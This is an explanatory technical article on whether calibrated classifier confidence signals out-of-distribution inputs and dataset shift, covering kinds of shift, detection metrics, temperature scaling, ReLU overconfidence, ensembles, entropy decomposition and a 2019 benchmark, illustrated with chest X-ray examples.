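# Calibrated uncertainty as a signal of out-of-distribution inputs and dataset shift in self-learning systems

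## Confidence, calibration and kinds of distribution shift

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories, and most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Engineers would like that probability to drop whenever an input is unlike the training examples or the conditions that produce the inputs have changed, so that the system could stop, ask for help or learn something new. Whether it does has to be tested, and probabilities that are accurate on average can still fail to drop for an important input.

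The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. It determines which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels. Deployment is the use of the trained model on later inputs, which may come from a different distribution.

### An X-ray classifier changes hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. On new images from the first two systems, the network trained on both reached an AUROC of 0.931, meaning that it scored a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it 93.1% of the time. On the Indiana X-rays, its AUROC was 0.815.

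The fall in performance on the Indiana images seems to come mostly from the loss of a shortcut. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images, and a separate network could recognise an image from either of the first two hospitals more than 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore do well on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images by identifying the hospital and guessing accordingly. Ranking those images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the jointly trained network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so its 0.815 at Indiana looks unremarkable, though that figure is imprecise because the Indiana set had just 39 pneumonia cases.

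The predicted probabilities held up less well on data from another source. A plot of predicted against observed rates of disease has a slope of 1 when the two rise equally. Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047, for a network trained on Mount Sinai images and tested on NIH images, to 10.4 for the reverse. Accuracy, at least, often falls on outside data. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports, from a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, that 81% did worse on such data and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUROC.

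### Where the probability comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one, and the probability of class k is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For example, if a network that sorts X-rays into "pneumonia", "other disease" and "clear" produces logits of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network predicts "pneumonia", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to its prediction, is 0.844. Many X-ray classifiers make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each disease and use the sigmoid function, which is softmax for two classes.

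An ordinary classifier cannot answer "none of the above", because its probabilities must add up to one over the available classes. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a zip-code reader shown a page with a bug splattered across it. The classifier still has to divide its probability among the ten digits.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition formally:

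P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The probability in the formula is taken over a population of inputs, so calibration is a property of a model and a population together. A single answer cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, and a model can be calibrated on data from Mount Sinai but badly miscalibrated on data from Indiana.

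The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With 100 answers in two bins:

| Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
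| 60 | 0.9 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 24 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.06, all of it from overconfidence in the first bin, but it would be the same if the model had been underconfident there by the same amount.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 30 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, an accuracy of 0.75, the two bins would have gaps of 0.1 and 0.15 in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.12. Merging the bins would give a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.78, and the ECE would be 0. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence on bins and sensitivity to small test sets as major limitations of the measure.

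A classifier can also have a low ECE even though its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that a classifier with 80% accuracy is perfectly calibrated if it assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every prediction.

Guo and colleagues found that the kind of neural networks they studied tended to be overconfident, and they traced a likely reason to the training objective. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident about them. The fix they favoured, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. Engineers choose the T that maximizes the probability of the correct labels on held-out examples. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a top probability of 0.629 instead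 of 0.844, while a T below 1 raises the top probability. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out examples resemble future inputs. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, applied it to two networks trained on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. AUROC for two lung conditions fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. The temperatures fitted on CheXpert, all between 0.74 and 0.83, had no consistent effect on ECE on MIMIC-CXR. They raised the mean confidence of wrong answers for both networks on both conditions, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764.

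That last rise follows from arithmetic, because a T below 1 moves every yes-or-no answer away from 0.5, including the wrong ones. It is more informative that sharpening which suited the CheXpert images brought no reliable gain elsewhere. The evidence for this is limited, since the same 202 CheXpert images were used to select the networks, fit the temperatures and measure performance on CheXpert. But broader evidence supports it. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks, one of which used the same two X-ray collections, and found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

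### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a 0.5 probability of pneumonia. The image may be blurred, or radiologists may disagree about images like it. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. Or the X-ray may be of a child, and the training set may have included so few children that many models would fit it equally well but disagree about this image. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right, and training on more X-rays of children would reduce it.

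Valdenegro-Toro illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each reading is slightly off no matter how often the measurement is repeated. He illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a training set of a hundred dogs and one cat, where the obvious solution is to add more cats. The definition of aleatoric uncertainty specifies data "of the same kind" because different data can reduce it. A better scanner, for example, would produce images without the blur.

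Unfamiliar inputs mainly raise epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge) rather than aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data). Softmax confidence does not separate the two, so a value of 0.5 could reflect either. Methods that try to separate them, typically with an entropy-based formula, need more than one softmax output per input.

### What can change between training and use

Let X be the input, Y its correct label, P the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed, so P(X, Y) ≠ Q(X, Y). *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) classifies these shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes and which part stays the same.

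In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same (P(X) ≠ Q(X), while P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X)). For example, a hospital may buy a scanner that produces images with higher contrast, while the correct label for any given image stays the same. A model may still fail on the new images because it learned the relation only in the region its training examples covered.

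In label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not (P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), with P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y)). The pneumonia rates above show how much this can distort confidence. If an image's features are ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, Bayes' rule gives a probability of pneumonia of 84% at the hospital where 34.2% of images show it, and 9% at the hospital where 1.0% do. A model that still gives 84% at the second hospital is far too confident, even though the image itself is not unusual. Pure label shift would not change the model's AUROC, because the scores of patients with and without pneumonia would keep the same distributions.

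Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X). The 84% and 9% example also fits this formula, but the term usually refers to cases where the correct label for the same input has changed. The three hospitals may be such a case. Curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand from the radiologists' reports, whereas NIH and Mount Sinai each used a different language-processing program, so identical images could have received different labels.

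In semantic shift, some inputs belong to classes the model was not trained on. If C is the set of training classes, then Q(Y ∈ C) < 1. For example, a classifier trained to sort X-rays into bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis and clear lungs could not correctly label a COVID-19 case in 2020, however accurate it was on the three classes it was trained on.

Researchers use the names for kinds of shift inconsistently. Zhao uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden nuisance factor, instruction or mechanism, and Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as feature shift, his name for covariate shift. Real shifts also involve several changes at once. Compared with Mount Sinai's patients, Indiana's were younger (50 on average, versus 63) and had a recorded rate of pneumonia 34 times lower, and the two sites' data were labelled by different methods.

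A shift can also be real but harmless. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers along directions that don't affect the output of their final layers, so the outputs stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A monitor on the internal representations raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the logits never did.

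### An odd item, an odd source, a changed stream

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input from a different distribution than the training data. Dataset shift is a property of many inputs taken together, and either can occur without the other. A knee X-ray misfiled among ten thousand chest X-rays is an OOD input, but it hardly changes the overall distribution. If the share of pneumonia patients drops from a third to a hundredth, the distribution shifts a lot, even though each image could have come from the old one, so detecting the change requires counting cases across many images.

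An outlier is an item far from the bulk of the data, whatever its source, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different distribution than the training data. A chest X-ray of a patient whose heart lies on the right side is an outlier, but it is in-distribution if such patients appear at the training hospital at their usual low rate. Where two distributions overlap, no method can assign every item correctly, because the same image could have come from either.

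OOD inputs are also harder to detect when they resemble the training data (near-OOD) than when they don't (far-OOD). For the chest classifier, an X-ray showing a lung disease it hasn't learned is near-OOD, and a photograph of a cat is far-OOD. Researchers usually compare the two using public image collections. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes, as near-OOD and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as far-OOD. There is no sharp line between near and far. A test that uses only far-OOD inputs is easy, so it is worth checking which kind a reported result used.

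### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score passes a threshold. Detecting OOD inputs is a different task from classifying accurately. As Zhao observes, a medical model that refused every image from a new scanner would make few mistakes on the images it accepted but would be of little use.

The literature mostly uses two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. It is the same count of pairs as in the hospital example, but each pair now has one OOD input and one familiar input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so a lower value is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", with "familiar" as the positive class.

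For example, a detector might give 20 familiar inputs scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs scores of 10.5, 17.5, 30, 40 and 50. The first OOD input outscores 10 familiar ones, the second outscores 17, and the other three outscore all 20. That makes 87 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.87. To accept 95% of familiar inputs, the detector must accept every score up to 19. It then also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

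If the OOD scores are instead 7.5, 30, 40, 50 and 60, there are 7 + 80 = 87 winning pairs and the AUROC is again 0.87, but only one OOD input is accepted, so FPR95 drops to 20%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide differences at the single threshold a working system uses.

Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose the detector with an FPR95 of 40% screens 100,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. It catches 60 of the OOD images but also flags 5% of the familiar ones, nearly 5,000. Someone, such as a radiologist, then has to check all these flags, and only about one in 84 is right.

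High scores on easy pairings also call for caution because a network can still make confident predictions on some out-of-distribution inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits, tested it on pictures of clothing, and used the uncertainty of its predictions as the detection score. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still classified some items of clothing as digits with hardly any uncertainty.

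### Systems that learn from what they notice

A self-learning system controls when it learns after deployment and what it learns from. First it detects an input, or a run of inputs, that it cannot handle. Then it obtains an answer, perhaps from a person, a measurement or the way events turn out. It may also treat its own prediction as the correct label, which is called a pseudo-label. Finally it updates itself, usually by further training, to do better on similar inputs.

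In a hospital, the detector might set aside strange X-rays during the day for a radiologist to label in the evening and the network to train on overnight. An image that the detector misses never reaches the radiologist. If the network labels the images itself, its confident mistakes become training examples. Training on the new images can also worsen performance on the old ones.

A much stronger, contested claim is that a system that can recognize what it doesn't know, and then teach itself what it lacks, would keep widening its competence until it had general intelligence. The system would have to notice its gaps, obtain correct answers and update without losing what it has already learned, all far beyond the settings in which anyone has measured these abilities, and success at one is not evidence for the others.

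## Why a calibrated model can miss an unfamiliar input

A model can be calibrated without being able to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the reverse is also possible. If a model is perfectly calibrated on its training distribution, any change to its outputs on inputs that this distribution never produces leaves it perfectly calibrated, because calibration is averaged only over inputs the distribution does produce. A calibration test on familiar data therefore does not constrain the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A few invented models show how far apart the two properties can be. In each case, the detector is the simplest one available, which flags an input when the model's confidence is low.

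### Calibration without detection, and the reverse

A model that ignores its input and always gives each of two equally common classes a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, like Valdenegro-Toro's classifier with a constant confidence of 0.8. But it is useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it gives them the same confidence as familiar ones. AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, so the model's AUROC is 0.5.

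*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example. Suppose a classifier is correct on 70% of the images it calls malignant and 80% of those it calls benign. Setting its confidence to 0.7 for every malignant answer and 0.8 for every benign one would make it well calibrated without changing its accuracy, but its confidence would no longer distinguish a clear image from a doubtful one. A photograph of a cat that the classifier called benign would get 0.8, like any other benign answer.

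Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to every familiar input and 0.8 to every unfamiliar one. A threshold of 0.85 separates the two groups perfectly, so the AUROC is 1 and the FPR95 is 0. Yet if the model is right about only 60% of familiar inputs, its ECE on them is 0.3. If the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes it never learned, all its answers to them are wrong, so a confidence of 0.8 is far too high. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the two values were 0.99 and 0.98.

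When there are two classes, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a positive number T, can also improve or ruin calibration without changing the AUROC. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits. A larger gap gives a higher confidence whatever T is, so changing T leaves the inputs in the same order, and the AUROC depends only on that order.

With three or more classes, the order can change. The confidence becomes 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dⱼ/T)), where dⱼ is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of class j, and the sum runs over all the other classes. At a low T, the runner-up accounts for nearly all of the sum, while at a high T every class contributes. Two inputs to a three-class model can swap places as a result:

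| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 6, 0 | 0.881 | 0.721 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

Raising T to 2 corrects the order of the two inputs if only the one in the top row is familiar, but reverses a correct order if only the other is familiar. Engineers choose T using only familiar examples, so nothing in the procedure makes a correction more likely than a reversal.

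Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on every familiar input and is right on 90% of them. Then a tenth of its inputs start to come from classes it never learned, and its confidence stays at 0.9. It gets all of these inputs wrong, so its overall accuracy drops to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81. The model was perfectly calibrated and is now overconfident by 0.09. Someone who checked a sample of the answers would notice the drop, but couldn't use the confidence to tell which inputs caused it, because it is the same for all of them.

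### Confidence far from the training data

Networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, have this weakness built in. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such a network becomes almost certain of some answer as an input moves far enough away in almost any direction.

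These networks consist of linear steps and ReLUs, so they are piecewise linear. Their input space divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Each region has its own matrix V and vector a, and the logits there are f(x) = Vx + a.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is α(Vₖ·x) + aₖ, which changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a gap that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its class approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

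For example, suppose two logits start equal and grow by 0.5 and 0.2 per unit of distance. The confidence is 0.574 at a distance of 1, 0.953 at 10 and 0.9999 at 30. A temperature of 2 would halve the gap between the logits, so the confidence would reach the same values at twice the distance, and no other fixed temperature would stop it from approaching 1 either.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the training examples, every function is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this and gave the distance at which it happens.

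The theorem describes what happens as an input moves outward without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the result doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note. It also doesn't cover the transformers behind today's language models, which rescale their internal values at every layer. It does prove that a ReLU network can be well calibrated on its training distribution and still have a confidence near 1 where it has seen no data.

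### Experiments that measured both properties

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports a similar gap on ordinary images. The paper tests a classifier, also called VOLTA, that compares each input with a learned prototype of every class. In one test, half of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, were familiar and the other half were not. The classifier's ECE on the familiar classes was only 0.026, but its AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar ones was 0.571, barely better than guessing. The best rival method had an AUROC of 0.560.

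In another test, CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one. Of the ten methods compared, VOLTA had the lowest ECE (0.010) but only the fifth-highest AUROC (0.802). A classifier that measures distances in a curved space had the highest AUROC (0.861) but the second-highest ECE (0.092). Temperature scaling had the third-lowest ECE and the lowest AUROC.

These results seem too weak to support the fundamental trade-off that Ray and Srivastava see in them. Across the ten methods, the correlation between the calibration and detection rankings is about −0.28, which could easily be chance. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, came second on calibration and third on detection. The comparison with VOLTA is also uneven, because VOLTA used features from a network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection,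 while the rivals used smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Changing one part of a single method gives a cleaner comparison. When Ray and Srivastava did this with a fuller version of VOLTA, calibration and detection did not move together. Replacing the fitted temperature with a fixed value of 1 improved the ECE from 0.024 to 0.007, while the AUROC fell from 0.833 to 0.820, a drop that could be noise because each version was run only three times. Using a shallower network instead raised the ECE to 0.032 and left the AUROC at 0.833.

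Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, tried to improve calibration by adding a penalty to the training loss for mismatches between confidence and accuracy on the training examples. CIFAR-100 was the familiar set and TinyImageNet the unfamiliar one. The penalty cut the ECE by more than 20% in an ordinary network and by 50% in a Bayesian network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of several networks drawn from it. It did not help either network detect unfamiliar images, as one would expect, since it depends only on familiar examples.

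Calibration methods sometimes improve OOD detection. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against SVHN, a far-OOD set of photographed house numbers. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.959. Temperature scaling increased this to 0.970, probably by reordering inputs as described above, and a penalty closely related to Huang's gave 0.983. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, did worse than ordinary training, at 0.926.

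It isn't clear that better calibration caused these gains. On CIFAR-100, where Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also report calibration for the same kind of network, all three methods had a higher ECE than ordinary training (0.080 to 0.110, compared with 0.060). A method can apparently reorder the confidences for reasons that have little to do with calibration. Good calibration on familiar data also doesn't guarantee good calibration after a shift, as Ovadia and colleagues found in a 2019 benchmark.

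### Calibrating over a mixture

A model's confidence can be accurate when some inputs are unfamiliar only if the model is calibrated over a population that contains them. This population is the mixture (1 − π)P + πU, where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, P is the distribution of familiar inputs and U is the distribution of unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar inputs come from new classes, the model also needs an "unknown" answer, which is correct for those inputs. Its answers, including "unknown", should then be right as often as its confidence in them implies.

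This condition is still not enough for detection. The model whose accuracy dropped to 81% could become calibrated over the mixture by lowering its confidence from 0.9 to 0.81 on every input, but its AUROC would remain 0.5. A calibrated detector needs both a score that separates the two kinds of input and a way to convert that score accurately into a probability.

The conversion depends on π, just as the probability of pneumonia depended on how common the disease was at each hospital. If a score is nine times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, an input with that score has a 50% chance of being unfamiliar when 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, but only an 8% chance when 1% are. Engineers rarely know π in advance, and they know even less about U.

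One response is to train the network to be unsure about a chosen set of unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with ordinary images and half with blurred noise, and the loss penalized the network's highest class probability on the noise. The network could still be confident about images very close to the noise, so they developed a second version that searches around each noise image for the point of highest confidence and trains on that. This also reduced confidence on unrelated image collections, with a test error similar to that of ordinary training.

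Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, used real photographs as the outliers, following an earlier method known as confidence minimization. They added this term to the training loss, with a weight of 0.5:

C = −Σₓ Σₖ log p(k | x),

where x runs over the outliers and k over the classes. For each outlier the term is smallest when every class has the same probability, so with 100 classes it pushes the confidence towards 0.01.

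Detection is measured here by the best possible chance of correctly telling from the confidence whether an input is familiar, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common. This chance is (1 + TV)/2, where TV, the total variation distance, is half the area between the confidence distributions for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The chance is 0.5 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. After training on the outliers, it was close to 1.

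That result is limited because the 6,000 outliers used for training and the 4,000 used for testing all came from TinyImageNet. The network could have done well by learning what TinyImageNet images look like, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to unfamiliar images from another source.

Training on outliers can also make the network underconfident, which harms its performance on familiar inputs. Huang tried to compensate by adding a small second network that rejects inputs where it predicts that confidence and accuracy will differ. The full system, which combined Bayesian training, a calibration penalty, outliers and rejection, beat the same system without the calibration penalty on accuracy, calibration and detection, but only when it accepted fewer than about half of the familiar inputs. On an easier pairing, CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, it could accept 70% of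 the familiar inputs and classify about 99% of those correctly, with near-perfect detection of the unfamiliar ones.

A detector with a simple threshold rejects inputs with total confidence, even when their scores are close to the threshold. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) tried to calibrate the extra "I don't know" answer without using any unfamiliar examples.

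The method takes held-out familiar examples and relabels the 5% with the most suspicious detection scores as "unknown". It then learns a curve that turns the detection score into an additional logit. A softmax over all the logits gives a probability for each known class and for "unknown". An input can be 30% likely to be unknown, for example, and strong evidence for a known class can outweigh a mildly suspicious score.

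Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tested this on networks trained on ImageNet, using four detection scores. With a score based on distance to the nearest familiar examples, the share of iNaturalist images (far-OOD nature photographs) that the system failed to flag as unknown fell from 58.5% to 51.1%, and the ECE on those images fell from 0.196 to 0.146. But on artistic renditions of familiar classes, which the system should still have recognized, the ECE rose from 0.545 to 0.574.

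After the change, the ECE on two near-OOD collections was still high, ranging from 0.17 to 0.49 depending on the score and the collection. On familiar test images it was about 0.06 for three of the four scores. One likely reason is that the relabelled examples are only the oddest of the familiar images, used as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar image need not resemble them or have a suspicious score. The relabelling also builds in the assumption that 5% of inputs are unknown.

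Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suspect that no method can estimate uncertainty without strong assumptions, because any model ignores most of the ways in which two inputs can differ. Li and colleagues make a related criticism of OOD detectors in general. For instance, a network that classifies shapes may have learned to ignore colour. If it is then given a familiar shape in a new colour, its internal representation may look normal. Whether it should be uncertain depends on what its users want it to recognize.

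## Measuring what the model does not know

A single network's confidence can stay high far from the training data, but several networks that fit the same data equally well will often disagree there. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty rely on this disagreement. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every input. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, but the standard deviation grows, so the user can see that they are unreliable.

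Training points between −π and π do not constrain the model's predictions at 2π, so they do not force its standard deviation to grow there. The model's behaviour there depends on its design and training.

### Splitting the entropy

The most common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the entropy in bits is H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

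Suppose an ensemble has M networks and network m gives class k a probability of pₘₖ. The ensemble predicts the average, p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ, and the entropy of this average, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. The mean of the members' own entropies, (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. It is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew which member to believe. Subtracting it from the total leaves the estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

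H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) = (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘₖ log₂(pₘₖ / p̄ₖ).

The right-hand side follows from writing out H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log₂ p̄ₖ, replacing the p̄ₖ outside the logarithm with its definition, and combining the logarithms. For each member, the sum over k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that member's prediction and the average. This divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical, so the whole expression is zero when all members agree and grows as they diverge. The expression equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the number of bits we expect to learn about the label by finding out which member to believe.

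A Bayesian network uses the same formula but averages over its distribution of weights instead of over members. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) traces this use of the formula to 2017 work by Gal and colleagues, which built on a 1956 paper by Lindley about choosing experiments.

Two ensembles, each with two members and two classes, show what the split adds:

| Member A | Member B | Total (bits) | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information |
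| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for each class in both rows, so neither the confidence nor the total entropy can distinguish the rows. In the top row, both members treat the input as ambiguous. In the bottom row, each member is almost certain of a different class, so the input is a good candidate for labelling. But if both members gave 0.99 to the same wrong class, the mutual information would be 0 and the total entropy only 0.08 bits, because the formula can only detect ignorance that makes the members disagree.

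### How the methods produce disagreement

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, often five or ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. At test time, the ensemble averages the copies' probabilities. Ten copies take about ten times as much computation and storage as one. Training makes the copies agree on most training examples. They can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but the training loss does not reward them for it. Hein and colleagues proved that each ReLU network gives one answer a probability near 1 far from the data, so the ensemble is uncertain there only if its copies favor different answers.

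Monte Carlo dropout gets differing predictions from a single network. Ordinary dropout switches off random activations during training to reduce overfitting, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input many times with different activations switched off, and averages the results. It stores only one network but needs a full pass for every sample. Because all the passes use the same weights, their predictions may differ less than those of separately trained networks.

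A last-layer Laplace approximation adds uncertainty estimates to a trained network. It replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on them, whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. If changing a weight slightly would raise the loss a lot, the data determine that weight well and its distribution is narrow. At test time the rest of the network runs once and only the last layer needs repeated sampling, so the method adds little computation. The variance of a logit is φᵀΣφ, where φ is the vector of features entering the last layer and Σ is the covariance of the weights behind that logit. This variance is large when the features are large or point in a direction that was rare in training.

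This can limit overconfidence far from the data. In the earlier example, the gap between two logits grew by 0.3 per unit of distance and the confidence approached 1. Suppose uncertainty about the last layer gives that rate a standard deviation of 0.3. Far from the data, almost every sampled version of the layer still gives one class a probability near 1, but in 16% of them it is the other class. The average confidence therefore levels off at 0.84, with a mutual information of about 0.63 bits. But if the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, the Laplace approximation gives both inputs the same uncertainty.

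Distance-aware networks try to avoid giving similar features to inputs that are far apart. During training, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how far each layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input, keeping the corrections small also stops a layer from merging inputs that were far apart. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose variance grows with distance from the training examples. This distance is measured in the network's features, so uncertainty can rise only for inputs that differ from the training data in those features. SNGP needs only one network and one pass.

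Evidential networks learn to output their own uncertainty. For each class k, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence, and adding 1 gives a parameter αₖ. These parameters define a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities, and the predicted probability of class k is αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ. With two classes, the parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each class a predicted probability of 0.5, but the mutual information falls from 0.28 bits with no evidence to 0.007 bits with 98 units. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a common version whose training loss rewards accurate predictions and penalizes evidence for misclassified examples.

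An evidential network needs only one pass, but versions differ in how they lower the evidence for unfamiliar inputs. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, group them by design. Prior networks learn to output a flat Dirichlet distribution on a chosen set of OOD examples. Posterior networks estimate the density of training examples around an input's features. Several other versions have no component for unfamiliar inputs.

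### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such methods under dataset shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* For images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. The corruptions did not change the correct labels. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the corrupted versions.

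| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

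Ensembles were the most robust to increasing corruption. Temperature scaling did well on clean and mildly corrupted images, and its lower-quartile calibration error on CIFAR-10 (0.022) was better than the ensemble's (0.031), but its error rose steeply under stronger corruption. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone. Five members were enough for most of the benefit.

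The ranking was different on other data. In a test on 37 million records of online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categories with random new ones. Monte Carlo dropout had the lowest median ECE (0.085), while the ensemble (0.100) and temperature scaling (0.113) both did worse than no correction (0.097). On shifted MNIST digits, the best method was variational inference, which learns a distribution for every weight, but it was hard to get working on ImageNet.

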